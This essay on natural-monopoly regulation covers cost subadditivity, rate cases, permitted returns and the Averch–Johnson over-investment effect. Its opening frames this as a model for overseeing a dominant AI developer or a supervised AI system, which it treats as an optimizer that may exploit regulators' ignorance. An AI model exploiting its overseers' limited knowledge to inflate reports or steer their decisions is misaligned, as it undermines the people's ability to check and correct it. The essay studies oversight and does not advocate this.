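# Natural monopoly regulation as a model for overseeing a dominant AI developer or system

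## Natural monopoly and the pricing problem it creates

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can supply the whole demand at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Piped water is the standard example; local electricity lines, gas mains and railway track are others. American states began setting up commissions to control railway rates in the 1870s, and governments have since tried many ways of keeping such firms' prices reasonable without driving them out of business. The firms adapted to the rules and sometimes profited from them. That history is relevant to artificial intelligence because a single AI developer might come to hold a similar position, with no competitor able to challenge it and with officials overseeing it who know far less about its systems than it does. An AI system that pursues objectives under human supervision would raise a related problem. AI development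 may or may not meet the economic test for a natural monopoly, but the regulators' experience could be useful either way.

### The firm as an optimizer

A baker who charges too much loses customers to the baker across the road. This competition keeps his price near his costs, so nobody has to inspect his accounts. Adam Smith called this the invisible hand. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, sets it beside Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into separate operations lets the same number of workers make far more pins. The two ideas were compatible in 1776, but a century later they conflicted. If labour divides more efficiently inside a large firm than between small ones, the cheapest arrangement may be one firm for the whole market, which leaves no competitor to hold down its prices. The conflict became acute with the railways. Governments in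 Britain and the United States often chartered rival companies and encouraged them to compete, which led to overbuilding and price wars that ended in bankruptcies, mergers or cartels.

Economists usually model a firm as what could be called an optimizer, meaning anything that reliably selects actions that score high on some objective, whether or not it has desires. The firm's objective is profit. When it has rivals, the most profitable actions are mostly ones that customers like, such as cutting prices or fixing faults. Without rivals, a different action becomes the most profitable, even though nothing inside the firm has changed. The resulting harm comes from the firm's objective combined with its position, not from malice. A dominant optimizer is an optimizer, such as a firm or an AI system, that no rival is strong enough to discipline.

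Having monopoly power is not in itself illegal under US antitrust law, which targets anticompetitive conduct. A firm that controls a natural monopoly can dominate its rivals without such conduct, McNish points out, so a court may have nothing to forbid.

Real firms don't always maximize profit. In *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, a survey of the field, Joskow (2007) notes that managers sheltered from competition may prefer perks and an easy life to profit, and that costs then rise above what the work requires. A supervisor therefore has to watch for both the harm a monopolist can do by pursuing profit and the waste that can result when its managers neglect it.

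### The cost test

The formal test concerns cost alone. Write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. Cost is subadditive at Q if, for every way of splitting Q into two amounts Q1 and Q2,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2),

and likewise for splits among more firms. The market is a natural monopoly if this holds over the whole range of demand.

In the simplest case, a firm bears a fixed cost F however much it makes, plus a constant marginal cost c, the cost of supplying one more unit. A second firm adds a second F and saves nothing, so one firm is always cheaper. Borenstein (2026), in *When Monopoly Comes Naturally*, gives the example of two water companies that each cover the whole city but serve different houses on the same blocks. They would have to lay two sets of pipes down every street.

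Subadditivity and economies of scale (an average cost that falls as output grows) are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. For a firm with one product, falling average cost guarantees subadditivity, but costs can remain subadditive after average cost starts to rise. In Joskow's example, a firm's total cost is 1 + q², where q is output, so its average cost is lowest at one unit and rises from there. Producing 1.2 units costs a single firm 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 each spend 2.72 in total. A single firm remains cheaper until output reaches about 1.41 units (the square root of 2).

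With several products, even economies of scale do not guarantee that a single firm can produce everything at the lowest cost. Joskow uses an example from the economist William Sharkey, in which a firm making quantities q1 and q2 of two goods has a cost of q1 + q2 plus the cube root of q1 × q2. Doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost, so there are economies of scale. Yet eight units of each good cost 20 in one firm and 16 in two specialised ones, because producing the goods together adds to the cost.

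A firm's size is a poor guide to whether it is a natural monopoly. In Joskow's illustration, a gas distributor might exhaust its economies of scale at around 3 million customers, yet running a competitor's pipes down the same streets would still be wasteful. Network effects differ from natural monopoly because they concern a service's value to customers. A telephone is worth more to each subscriber when more people have one, which can push a market towards a single supplier even where two could run the service just as cheaply. Network effects can also affect costs, which is one reason people confuse them with natural monopoly. McNish would widen the definition of natural monopoly to include network effects, but would also narrow it by requiring that rival products be close to identical. He argues that almost all software has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, and that most of it still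 supports workable competition because the products differ.

For all the theory, Joskow finds surprisingly little empirical work measuring whether the industries that governments regulate as natural monopolies really have subadditive costs.

### One market in numbers

In a hypothetical town, yearly demand for water is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. A waterworks has a fixed cost of 1,200 a year and a marginal cost of 20 per unit. One firm spends 1,200 + 60 × 20 = 2,400 to supply 60 units. Two firms together spend 3,600 to supply the same amount, because each has to cover the fixed cost.

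Suppose two firms compete anyway. Each can gain customers by undercutting the other as long as the price is above 20, but at 20 neither recovers any of its fixed cost. Late nineteenth-century economists called this "ruinous" competition, and Hovenkamp's *United States Competition Policy in Crisis* describes the fifty years of trouble it caused for their theory of markets. Even if the firms stopped undercutting each other, customers would pay at most 1,600 above marginal cost at any single price, and two firms need 2,400 to cover their fixed costs, so one would have to leave the market. Joskow reports that such wars of attrition happened repeatedly among early electricity distributors, railways and urban transit lines, and more recently among cable television companies.

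The surviving firm can now choose its price. It earns P − 20 above marginal cost on each unit and sells 100 − P units, so its total margin is (P − 20)(100 − P). This is largest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. The table compares this price with two others. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firm's profit or minus its loss.

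| Price set at | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monopolist's choice | 60 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Average cost | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | −1,200 | 2,000 |

The monopoly price lowers the town's total surplus by 800 compared with the best outcome, and the true loss may be larger. A firm with 400 of profit to protect has reason to spend some of it on lobbying, or on spare capacity that deters entrants. Joskow notes that such spending could in principle use up the whole profit. Total surplus in this market would then fall by another 400, to 800.

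Joskow argues that the case for regulating prices and entry needs both strong economies of scale and large, long-lived sunk costs. Without sunk costs, the threat of entry would be enough to discipline a lone firm, according to the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in 1982. If a newcomer could enter the town's water market and leave again without losing its 1,200, any price above 40 would invite somebody to undercut the incumbent, so the incumbent would have to charge 40 and the town would need no regulator. But water pipes are a sunk cost, because once they are in the ground their owner cannot move them or get the money back. An incumbent with pipes already laid does better to sell at any price above 20 than to shut down, and a potential entrant can see that and has reason to stay out. Joskow calls the theory "an intellectual diversion"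 that at best makes clear how much sunk costs matter.

### The efficient price and the missing 1,200

A price of 20 gives the highest total surplus because people can buy water whenever they value it at more than it costs to supply. At 40, customers forgo 20 units that they value at between 20 and 40 each, a loss of 200 in surplus. Borenstein describes the same loss in today's electricity bills. A household that pays 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for power that costs society 12 cents to supply has less reason to buy an electric car or a heat pump. But charging 12 cents would leave the utility well short of its costs, and he says higher prices at peak hours generally won't close the gap.

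The efficient price therefore bankrupts the firm unless someone else provides 1,200 a year. Hotelling (1990), in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, a reprint of a 1938 article, argued that taxpayers should provide it. Everything should sell at marginal cost, he argued, and taxes on incomes, inheritances and land values should cover the fixed costs of railways, waterworks and power plants. He rejected the principle that each enterprise must cover its own costs.

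Coase (1946), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, replied that Hotelling and his allies had overlooked that a firm can charge a fixed fee for connection and a separate price for each unit. If the town's demand came from ten identical households, each could pay 120 a year plus 20 per unit. Together they would buy 80 units, and the firm would break even without any tax. Coase also objected that the subsidy removes the test of whether customers would have paid the full cost, so officials must guess whether the next waterworks is worth building. He added that it shifts income towards people who use such services, and that an income tax distorts choices too, since it discourages an extra hour of work much as a high price discourages buying an extra unit of water.

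Coase's solution works best in the case he studied, where every cost can be attributed to a particular customer, but most of a waterworks' costs are shared. If households differ in how much water they want, a flat charge of 120 will drive away those who want only a little, even though serving them would cost just 20 a unit. Coase left shared costs for later work. He also conceded that where two-part charges are impossible, the choice between average-cost pricing and Hotelling's subsidy is not clear-cut.

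In this example, average-cost pricing loses 200 of surplus. Raising 1,200 in tax is better only if the tax does less than 200 of damage elsewhere, about 17 per cent of the revenue. Torregrosa (1998), in *Financing a Nationalized Monopoly*, shows in a model of the whole economy that a government can choose a distorting tax that is still better than average-cost pricing. Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, judge that Coase's side won the debate of 1938 to 1950, but that the underlying issues are hard to resolve and can depend on the industry.

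### What the regulator has to know

Without a subsidy, a private firm must cover its costs from its customers, and the best single price that does so is 40. Finding that price means solving (P − 20)(100 − P) = 1,200, which requires the firm's internal figures for marginal cost (20) and fixed cost (1,200).

Suppose the regulator can observe demand and marginal cost but must rely on the firm to report its fixed cost. If the firm reports 1,500, the apparent break-even price is 50, and the firm earns a profit of 300. If it reports 1,600, the apparent break-even price rises to 60, which is the monopoly price. A regulator who trusts the report can therefore approve the same price the firm would have charged without regulation.

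A sceptical regulator can also set the price too low. If it puts the fixed cost at 700, it will set a price of 30, and the firm will lose 500 a year. The firm may keep pumping for a while, because its pipes are already in the ground and 30 is more than the 20 per unit it saves by stopping. But it won't replace the pipes when they wear out. Joskow uses the term "hold-up" for the danger that a regulator can push the price down to running costs once a firm has sunk its money. Investors who expect that will not build, so he thinks legal limits on the regulator matter as much as limits on the firm.

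Even an honest report of 1,200 would show only what the firm spends, not what a well-run firm would need to spend.

### The possible responses

A government can leave a natural monopoly alone. Richard Posner argued in 1969, in an essay summarised in the Cato Institute's *Posner on monopolies* (1999), that people exaggerate the evils of natural monopoly and that regulation is expensive and of doubtful effect. A government can also own the service, as many countries did with electricity and telephones until late in the twentieth century. It can auction the right to be the monopolist to the firm that promises customers the lowest price, an idea Harold Demsetz put forward in 1968. Or it can leave the firm in private hands and regulate what it charges. American states and the federal government mostly chose regulation and assigned it to commissions with their own engineers and accountants and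 the power to inspect the companies' books.

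## Rate-of-return regulation by a utility commission

American utility commissions grew out of the railway commissions of the 1870s. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), a case about grain warehouses in Chicago, the Supreme Court allowed a state to cap the prices of a private business if the public interest in it was strong enough. States extended commission regulation to electricity about thirty years later, partly because the electric companies wanted it.

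### Insull and the regulatory bargain

After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, private electric companies competed under city franchises until, like the railways, they overbuilt and merged. Many towns ran their own power plants, and a political movement wanted more to do so. The private companies promoted state regulation to ward off that threat, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026). Samuel Insull, an Edison protégé who ran one of these companies, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to prevent municipal ownership. A state commission would limit his prices, but it would also keep out competitors and leave the business in private hands. Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most other states followed within a decade or so.

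Under the resulting bargain, the utility gets an exclusive territory and the right to recover its reasonable costs. In return, it must serve everyone in the territory who asks, at prices the commission controls. About three quarters of American electricity and gas customers now buy from investor-owned companies on these terms.

### A rate case

Commissions set prices ("rates" in American usage) in a proceeding called a rate case. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studies the significant electricity and gas cases from 1980 to 2022 and reports that a case takes about ten months on average.

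The utility usually begins by filing a request for new prices, supported by accounts and written testimony. Its figures describe a test year, a 12-month period used to represent the years in which the new prices will apply. A past test year uses real figures that may be out of date, while a future one relies on forecasts.

In the next stage, discovery, the commission's staff and the other parties send the utility written questions, which it must answer. The outside parties, known as intervenors, often include a state consumer advocate, large industrial customers and environmental groups, and they file testimony from their own experts. At the hearing, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses under oath. The commissioners then issue an order that sets the utility's total revenue and the price for each class of customer.

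Many cases settle earlier. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that permitted returns to shareholders were about 0.3 percentage points lower in cases that did not settle, though this is only a correlation. Electric utilities in their data asked for an average increase of $90 million and got $44 million. A utility that expects a cut has reason to ask for more, so the gap does not prove that the commissions were strict.

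The losing side can go to court. After two Connecticut gas companies appealed, the state's regulator ordered rate cuts a second time in September 2026 (Moritz, 2026, *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts*).

### The revenue formula

The order rests on one sum:

Required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)

Operating cost includes fuel, wages and repairs. Through depreciation, customers repay investors for plant over its useful life, so a line that lasts 20 years adds a twentieth of its cost to each year's revenue. The rate base is the invested capital that customers have not yet repaid, and the permitted return compensates investors for leaving it in the business.

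Take a hypothetical utility with operating costs of $300 million a year, depreciation of $50 million, taxes of $30 million and a rate base of $1,000 million. The commission permits a return of 7 per cent. In millions of dollars,

300 + 50 + 30 + (7% × 1,000) = 450.

If the utility has $450 million in costs to recover and sells 4.5 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes the method as dividing costs by sales. If sales grow faster than costs, the price falls for everyone at the next rate case.

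The 7 per cent is an average of the interest rate on debt and the return allowed to shareholders. Suppose lenders and shareholders each supplied half of the capital. If lenders charge 4.5 per cent interest and the commission allows a return on equity of 9.5 per cent, the average is 7 per cent. These values are realistic. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* found an average return on equity of 9.69 per cent, a cost of debt of 4.49 per cent and an overall return of 7.12 per cent in electricity cases since 2020.

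Shareholders in the example earn $47.5 million on their $500 million. One more percentage point of return would add $5 million, and customers would also have to cover the income tax on that profit. At a tax rate of 26 per cent, customers would pay about $6.8 million more, or 1.5 per cent of the bill.

Customers reimburse the utility for fuel and wages without a markup, so its profit comes from its capital. The resulting incentive to own more capital than it needs is known as the Averch–Johnson effect.

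### Which costs count

A commission can reject costs in the filing. Under the prudence test, it asks whether a reasonable manager would have spent the money given what the firm knew at the time. If not, shareholders bear the cost. The test doesn't allow hindsight, so spending on a power plant that turned out badly can still pass.

Under the "used and useful" test, an asset enters the rate base only if it is in service and customers benefit from it. This test can conflict with the prudence test. Pennsylvania utilities spent money on nuclear plants that they later cancelled. The spending had been prudent at the time, but state law kept it out of customers' bills because the plants never ran. The Supreme Court upheld that result in Duquesne Light v. Barasch (1989).

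### The constitutional minimum

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the courts have applied this rule to prices set so low that they confiscate investors' money. The rule protects utilities from the "hold-up" that Joskow describes.

In Bluefield Water Works (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that a 6 per cent return was too low for a West Virginia water company. It said a utility may earn what investors generally get from businesses of similar risk, but has no right to the profits of a speculative venture. At the time, courts also expected commissions to base prices on the "fair value" of a utility's property. This method was circular, because the property's value depends on the prices the utility may charge.

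The Court dropped the requirement in Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas (1944). It held that commissions could use any method if the resulting rates were reasonable, meaning that the company could maintain its finances, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risks. Hope left commissions a lot of discretion. It also made the legal standard depend on something nobody can observe directly, the cost of equity, which is the return shareholders require to invest in the company.

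### What the commission has to find out

Nearly every number in the formula starts with the firm.

| The commission needs | Main source | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | The utility's accounts | They record what the firm spent, not what an efficient firm would have spent |
| Rate base | The utility's property and project records | Staff must judge old decisions from the firm's own documents |
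| Depreciation | The utility's engineering studies | Nobody knows exactly how long an asset will last |
| Future sales | The utility's forecast | Outsiders know less about who plans to connect |
| Cost of equity | Share prices and other market data | Experts disagree about how to estimate it |

Demand forecasts can be very inaccurate. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, stopped accepting new data centres around Columbus in 2023 because it expected more demand than its network could carry. It later won approval for a tariff that commits large data centres to 12-year contracts. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* reports that the company then cut its forecast from roughly 30 gigawatts to about 13, which led critics to say it had overstated the problem.

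Most of the evidence on the cost of equity, by contrast, is public, and the utility has no obvious advantage in reading it beyond its expertise and money. Ellis (2025), in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, notes that utilities can charge customers for the experts they hire, while their opponents work with limited budgets. Four firms supplied more than 90 per cent of the utilities' testimony on returns in over 60 cases open in November 2023. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions often round the return on equity to a whole number, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. They suggest that the regulator publish its own estimate first, so that the utility's request no longer anchors the discussion.

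### Regulatory lag

A utility's prices stay fixed until its next rate case, so it keeps what it saves in the meantime. This delay, called regulatory lag, gives the utility some incentive to cut costs, which it would not have if prices followed costs exactly.

Suppose the utility in the example cuts its operating cost by $10 million just after the commission's order. The price remains 10 cents, so the firm keeps an extra $10 million a year before tax. If the next case comes three years later, required revenue then falls to $440 million and the price to about 9.8 cents, which passes the saving on to customers. Shareholders would likewise bear a $10 million cost increase until the next case. The incentive to cut costs weakens as that case approaches, because a saving made a month before prices change earns the firm only a month's extra profit.

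Regulatory lag would be more even-handed if rate cases came at fixed times, but utilities can usually choose when to file. A utility will file soon if its costs have risen but can wait if they have fallen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap between the permitted return on equity and the yield on government bonds was 0.14 percentage points wider for each extra year a case's prices stayed in force. Permitted returns also rose faster when bond yields went up than they fell when yields went down. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend holding rate cases on a fixed schedule.

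Commissions have also removed the lag for some costs. In the 1960s and 1970s, they began to let prices follow fuel costs automatically, which protects the utility when fuel prices jump but weakens its reason to buy fuel cheaply. Similar adjustments, often called trackers, now cover other costs. *Indiana regulators investigate utility ROEs, ‘trackers’ in affordability review* (Howland, 2026) reported that Indiana's commission began investigating trackers and permitted returns in 2026.

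### The dispute over permitted returns

S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) reports an average permitted return on equity for electric utilities of 9.84 per cent, both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. With electricity bills rising, critics argue that this is well above what shareholders require. Some cite profit as a share of revenue, and so of customers' bills, rather than as a return on investment. *Paying for Their Profits* (Tait, Sturgis and Green, 2026) found that this share averaged nearly 13 per cent for utilities from 2021 to 2024. In the worked example, the same $47.5 million profit is 9.5 per cent of equity and 10.6 per cent of revenue.

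Experts commonly estimate the cost of equity with the capital asset pricing model:

Cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. Small changes in these inputs can change the result substantially. If the risk-free rate is 4.5 per cent, a beta of 0.6 and a premium of 5 points give a return of 7.5 per cent, while a beta of 0.9 and a premium of 6 points give 9.9 per cent. Real disputes span a similar range. In a Maryland case that Utility Dive described in July 2026, the utility Pepco asked for 10.5 per cent, up from 9.5, and the state's consumer advocate proposed 7.7.

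Dunkle Werner and Jarvis applied the model with three sets of assumptions. Under the central set, they estimated that permitted returns were about 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades. Under the set most favourable to utilities, the gap was still 0.5 to 2 points. American returns were also up to 4 points higher than British ones, although the two countries' utilities and investors differ. They estimated the excess cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year on average, in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of it comes directly from the higher return, and only about $1 billion from extra capital. Their earlier draft, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2022), had a much wider range of $2 billion to $20 billion. The journal version, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis,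 2026), keeps the $7 billion estimate.

Campaigners often say that utilities' excess profits cost customers $50 billion a year, or $300 per household. ILSR's *Five Tactics for Fighting Utility Rate Gouging* attributes both figures to Ellis, a former utility executive who now testifies for critics of the industry. He calculates the total in a footnote. An investment that earns exactly what investors require should be worth what they put in, but in November 2024 the stock market valued utilities at 2.3 times the book value of their equity. Ellis infers that 1 − 1/2.3, or about 56 per cent, of their expected $71 billion profit was excess. That is $40 billion, or about $55 billion with tax, which he rounds down to $50 billion in the text.

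The shortcut overstates the excess. For a permitted return of 9.7 per cent, it implies that shareholders require only 4.2 per cent, less than the roughly 4.5 per cent that ten-year government bonds pay. Ellis acknowledges that the shortcut ignores growth and gives a fuller formula. If investors expect profits to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, the required return rises to 5.6 per cent and the total drops to around $40 billion.

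That is still far above $7 billion, but much of the difference comes from timing. The lower figure is an average over thirty years, and utilities have since grown much bigger. Ellis puts their book equity at $660 billion in 2023, so each percentage point of excess return would now cost customers about $9 billion a year, including tax, and a gap of 2 points would cost roughly $18 billion.

Ellis's better evidence comes from the forecasts of 34 investment firms. In the first half of 2023, the firms expected the American stock market to return 6.7 per cent a year on average over the long run, and the highest forecast was 8.3 per cent. Commissions were allowing utilities a return of 9.6 per cent, even though utility shares are usually less risky than the market.

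The industry's defenders reply that permitted returns have fallen over the past two decades. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure adds that commissions have granted less than utilities requested in most cases since 2020, and that share prices reflect many things besides permitted returns. The point about share prices is a fair objection to Ellis's total. The decline in returns is a weaker defence, because the critics say the cost of capital fell further. But bond yields have risen since the very low rates of 2008 to 2022, so the gap between permitted returns and the cost of capital is probably smaller now than at the end of Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data.

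Defenders also warn that cutting returns could backfire. *Don't gut the utility model just as we need it most* (Aaronson, 2026) argues that cuts would leave the grid more fragile without lowering bills. Rating agencies did downgrade several Connecticut utilities, citing an unsupportive regulatory environment, and lower ratings make borrowing more expensive. But RMI, an energy research group, notes that customers pay the overall return on debt and equity, which can fall even if debt costs more. In the worked example, a one-point cut in the return on equity saves customers $6.8 million. The interest rate on all $500 million of debt, old and new, would have to rise by almost 1.4 points to cancel that saving. The larger danger is a cut so deep that it amounts to hold-up.

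So far commissions have moved cautiously. California's utilities asked for returns on equity of between 11 and 11.75 per cent (E&E News, *California regulators propose softening cuts to utilities' return on equity*). In December 2025 the state's commission set them close to 10 per cent, about 0.3 percentage points below the previous level (CPUC, 2025). In November 2026 Wisconsin's commission gave We Energies a smaller rate increase than it had requested and limited its profits on cost overruns (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*).

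Some legislators want to go much further. A Pennsylvania bill would cap the return on equity at 2 percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield, or about 6.5 per cent. A New York bill would cap it at 4 per cent, which is less than the federal government pays to borrow and would be hard to reconcile with Hope.

*The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project's model law based on Ellis's proposal, would require a utility that needs new equity to raise it in a competitive auction. The commission would have to use the result when setting the permitted return. Investors' bids would then show what return they require, which experts can now only estimate.

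## The Averch–Johnson effect: over-investment under a profit limit

When a regulator lets a utility earn a higher return on capital than investors require, the utility has a reason to own more capital than it needs. The RAND Corporation economists Averch and Johnson (1962) formally modelled this incentive in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* and applied the model to telephone and telegraph companies. They showed that a monopolist under a limit on its rate of return does not produce its output at the lowest cost.

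### A wasteful plant that raises profit

Suppose, leaving aside tax and depreciation, that investors require a return of 7 per cent and the commission permits 10 per cent. A utility can spend $100 million on a plant that would cut its fuel and labour costs by $6 million a year. The money could earn $7 million a year elsewhere at similar risk, so the plant wastes $1 million a year. A firm that had to sell at a fixed price would not build it.

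The regulated utility gains from the investment. At the next rate case, the commission cuts the allowance for operating costs by $6 million and adds $10 million for the return on the new capital, so customers pay $4 million more. The utility pays investors the $7 million return they require and has $3 million left over. Of the customers' extra $4 million, $3 million is a transfer to shareholders and $1 million is waste.

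### The model

The firm in the model uses capital K and labour L, where labour stands for everything the firm pays for as it goes along, including fuel. Its revenue is R(K, L), the wage is w and the cost of capital is r. It chooses K and L to maximize its profit,

R(K, L) − wL − rK,

subject to the limit

(R − wL) / K ≤ s.

The left side is revenue minus running costs, per dollar of capital, and s is the permitted return. The model assumes that s is above r but below the return the firm would earn without regulation, so the limit binds.

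The standard way to solve such a problem is to give the limit a price, λ, which measures how much the firm's profit would rise if the commission let it keep one more dollar. The firm then maximizes

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

Write R_L for the revenue that one more unit of labour brings in, and R_K for the revenue from one more unit of capital. At the maximum, a small change in either input makes no difference, which gives two conditions:

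(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0

(1 − λ)R_K − r + λs = 0

If λ were 1, the second condition would require s to equal r, which the model rules out. McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, sketches the rest of the proof that λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing both conditions by 1 − λ and rearranging gives

R_L = w

R_K = r − (s − r) × λ / (1 − λ).

The firm hires labour in the usual way, until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage. But it keeps buying capital past the point where the last dollar invested earns r, as if capital were cheaper than it is.

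To produce a given output at the lowest cost, a firm must get the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input. The regulated firm gets less from its last dollar of capital than from its last dollar of labour. It could therefore make the same output more cheaply with less capital and more labour.

When the limit binds, the firm earns a return of s on each dollar of capital and pays r for it, so its profit is (s − r)K. The firm therefore maximizes profit by owning as much capital as possible, as long as customers will pay enough to cover a return of s on all of it.

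### Tightening the limit makes the waste worse

As a commission lowers the permitted return, s, towards the cost of capital, r, each dollar of capital earns the firm less, and the firm needs more capital to make up for that. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the idea that lowering s towards r reduces the distortion among the common misunderstandings of the model.

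A hypothetical firm shows the size of the effect. Its output is the square root of K × L (capital times labour), a price cut of 1 per cent raises its sales by about 2 per cent, and its cost of capital is 7 per cent. Without regulation it would invest $1,000 million and earn a 21 per cent return on that investment.

| Permitted return | Capital ($m) | Profit above the cost of capital ($m a year) | Total cost above the minimum for that output | Price (monopoly = 100) |
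|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 140 | 0% | 100 |
| 15% | 1,657 | 133 | 1.4% | 85 |
| 10% | 3,043 | 91 | 7.0% | 69 |
| 8% | 4,253 | 43 | 11.9% | 62 |

At a permitted return of 10 per cent, λ is 0.55 and the firm treats capital as if it cost 3.3 per cent a year instead of 7. It uses $3,043 million of capital and spends $101 million a year on labour. The cheapest way to make the same output would use $2,100 million of capital and $147 million a year of labour, saving about $20 million a year.

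Customers in this example still do better under the tighter limits, because the price falls even as the waste grows. Regulation can therefore be worthwhile despite the Averch–Johnson effect. If the permitted return falls to 7 per cent, the firm earns no extra profit at any size, so it has no reason to choose the cheapest mix of inputs over any other.

The lecture notes correct two other common claims. A regulated firm does not necessarily produce more than an unregulated monopolist or use more capital per worker, although this firm does both. The model compares the firm with the cheapest way of producing the same output.

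### Gold-plating

People often call the Averch–Johnson effect "gold-plating", though that word properly means buying useless or needlessly expensive equipment. The $100 million plant is neither, since it runs every day and saves $6 million a year, and it would pass the "used and useful" test. This kind of over-investment is much harder to spot than an idle turbine. To reject the plant as imprudent, the commission would have to show that the utility should have expected savings of less than $7 million a year, and the utility has the best forecasts of those savings.

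In the model, useless equipment is usually a bad investment even for the firm. Each extra dollar of capital requires another 10 cents a year from customers. Useful equipment covers part of this by cutting running costs or producing more to sell. If the equipment is useless, the full amount must come from a higher price, which drives customers away. Useless equipment becomes attractive only if the firm already produces so much that selling more would lower its total revenue, because the firm can then add capital without adding output.

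Spare generating capacity is a less obvious case. McKay considers any excess gold-plating at worst, because a plant kept ready for peak demand does not replace fuel.

### The assumptions

The firm gains from extra capital only if its permitted return, s, is above its cost of capital, r. If s is below r, the firm loses money on every new dollar it invests, and the risk is too little investment, as in Joskow's "hold-up". Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the assumptions most favourable to utilities would put permitted returns in the 1980s and 1990s well below the cost of equity. They consider this implausible because utilities kept investing heavily.

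The model also assumes that prices adjust at once. With regulatory lag, the utility that builds the $100 million plant saves $6 million a year but owes investors $7 million, so it loses $1 million a year until its next rate case. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, summarises a broader objection that Joskow made in 1974. Commissions may use the profit limit to set prices at a formal hearing, but between hearings a firm can earn any return as long as it does not raise its prices. A utility whose costs keep falling might avoid a hearing for years. Cicala replies that automatic fuel adjustments, which spread in the late 1970s, tied revenue back to costs much as the model assumes.

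### The tests of the 1970s

Economists tested the model on American power plants and reached conflicting results. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, lists four studies from 1974 to 1978 that found over-investment in capital. Boyes reported in 1976 that the profit limit did not seem to bind. McKay rebuilt the data behind three of the earlier studies and found serious faults in each.

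Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, examined new steam plants from 1948 to 1966. He estimated how much more electricity a plant produced with extra equipment and with extra fuel, then compared the ratio of these gains with the ratio of equipment to fuel prices. He concluded that the plants had too much equipment and that the data "strongly confirmed" the Averch–Johnson effect. He excluded the plants from 1956 to 1959 because they gave drastically different results, which he blamed on a price-fixing conspiracy in the electrical industry.

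McKay objected to Courville's use of total plant cost, which mixes a plant's size with its efficiency. A plant's yearly output is almost proportional to the fuel it burns. A bigger plant lets a utility meet a higher peak in demand, but only a more efficient plant gets more electricity out of the same fuel. When McKay applied the same equation to 29 plants that were in Texas or belonged to cities or the federal government, the estimated contribution of capital was indistinguishable from zero.

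Spann (1974), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, estimated that λ was above zero and took this as confirmation of the Averch–Johnson effect. But a positive λ shows only that the profit limit binds. Taxes on property and corporate income make capital more expensive for a utility, which pushes it toward under-investment. After allowing for income tax, McKay found that Spann's data were consistent with no distortion.

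Petersen compared states in 1975 and found higher costs where regulation was tighter, as the model predicts. But most of the lightly regulated plants in his sample were in Texas, and all the Texas plants burned only gas. Gas plants are cheaper to build than coal plants, which could explain the difference even if regulation had no effect.

McKay then ran his own test of whether utilities had paid too much for efficiency given the price of fuel, and found no bias towards capital. As he acknowledged, this does not rule out the effect, because a utility can over-invest in ways that do not show up in a plant's accounts. It might build a plant when it could have bought power from a neighbour, or choose coal over gas for the sake of the extra equipment. Both an investigator and a commission would have difficulty detecting this, because they would need to know the price and availability of the options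 the utility rejected.

### Power plants that left regulation

A better comparison became possible in the late 1990s, when several states made utilities sell their power plants or move them to unregulated affiliates. The plants then competed to sell electricity, and their owners kept any savings. Cicala matched 87 of these plants, all coal-fired, with 101 others that stayed under the old rules, burned the same type of coal, and were within 200 miles.

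The clearest evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect comes from pollution control. Federal law capped sulphur emissions from the mid-1990s, and a coal plant could comply by switching to low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant, and a regulated utility can add that cost to its rate base. Of about 200 generating units that left regulation, only 3 installed a scrubber in the next six years. In 2009, when the data end, they were still about half as likely to have one as matched units that stayed regulated, and more of them had switched to low-sulphur coal.

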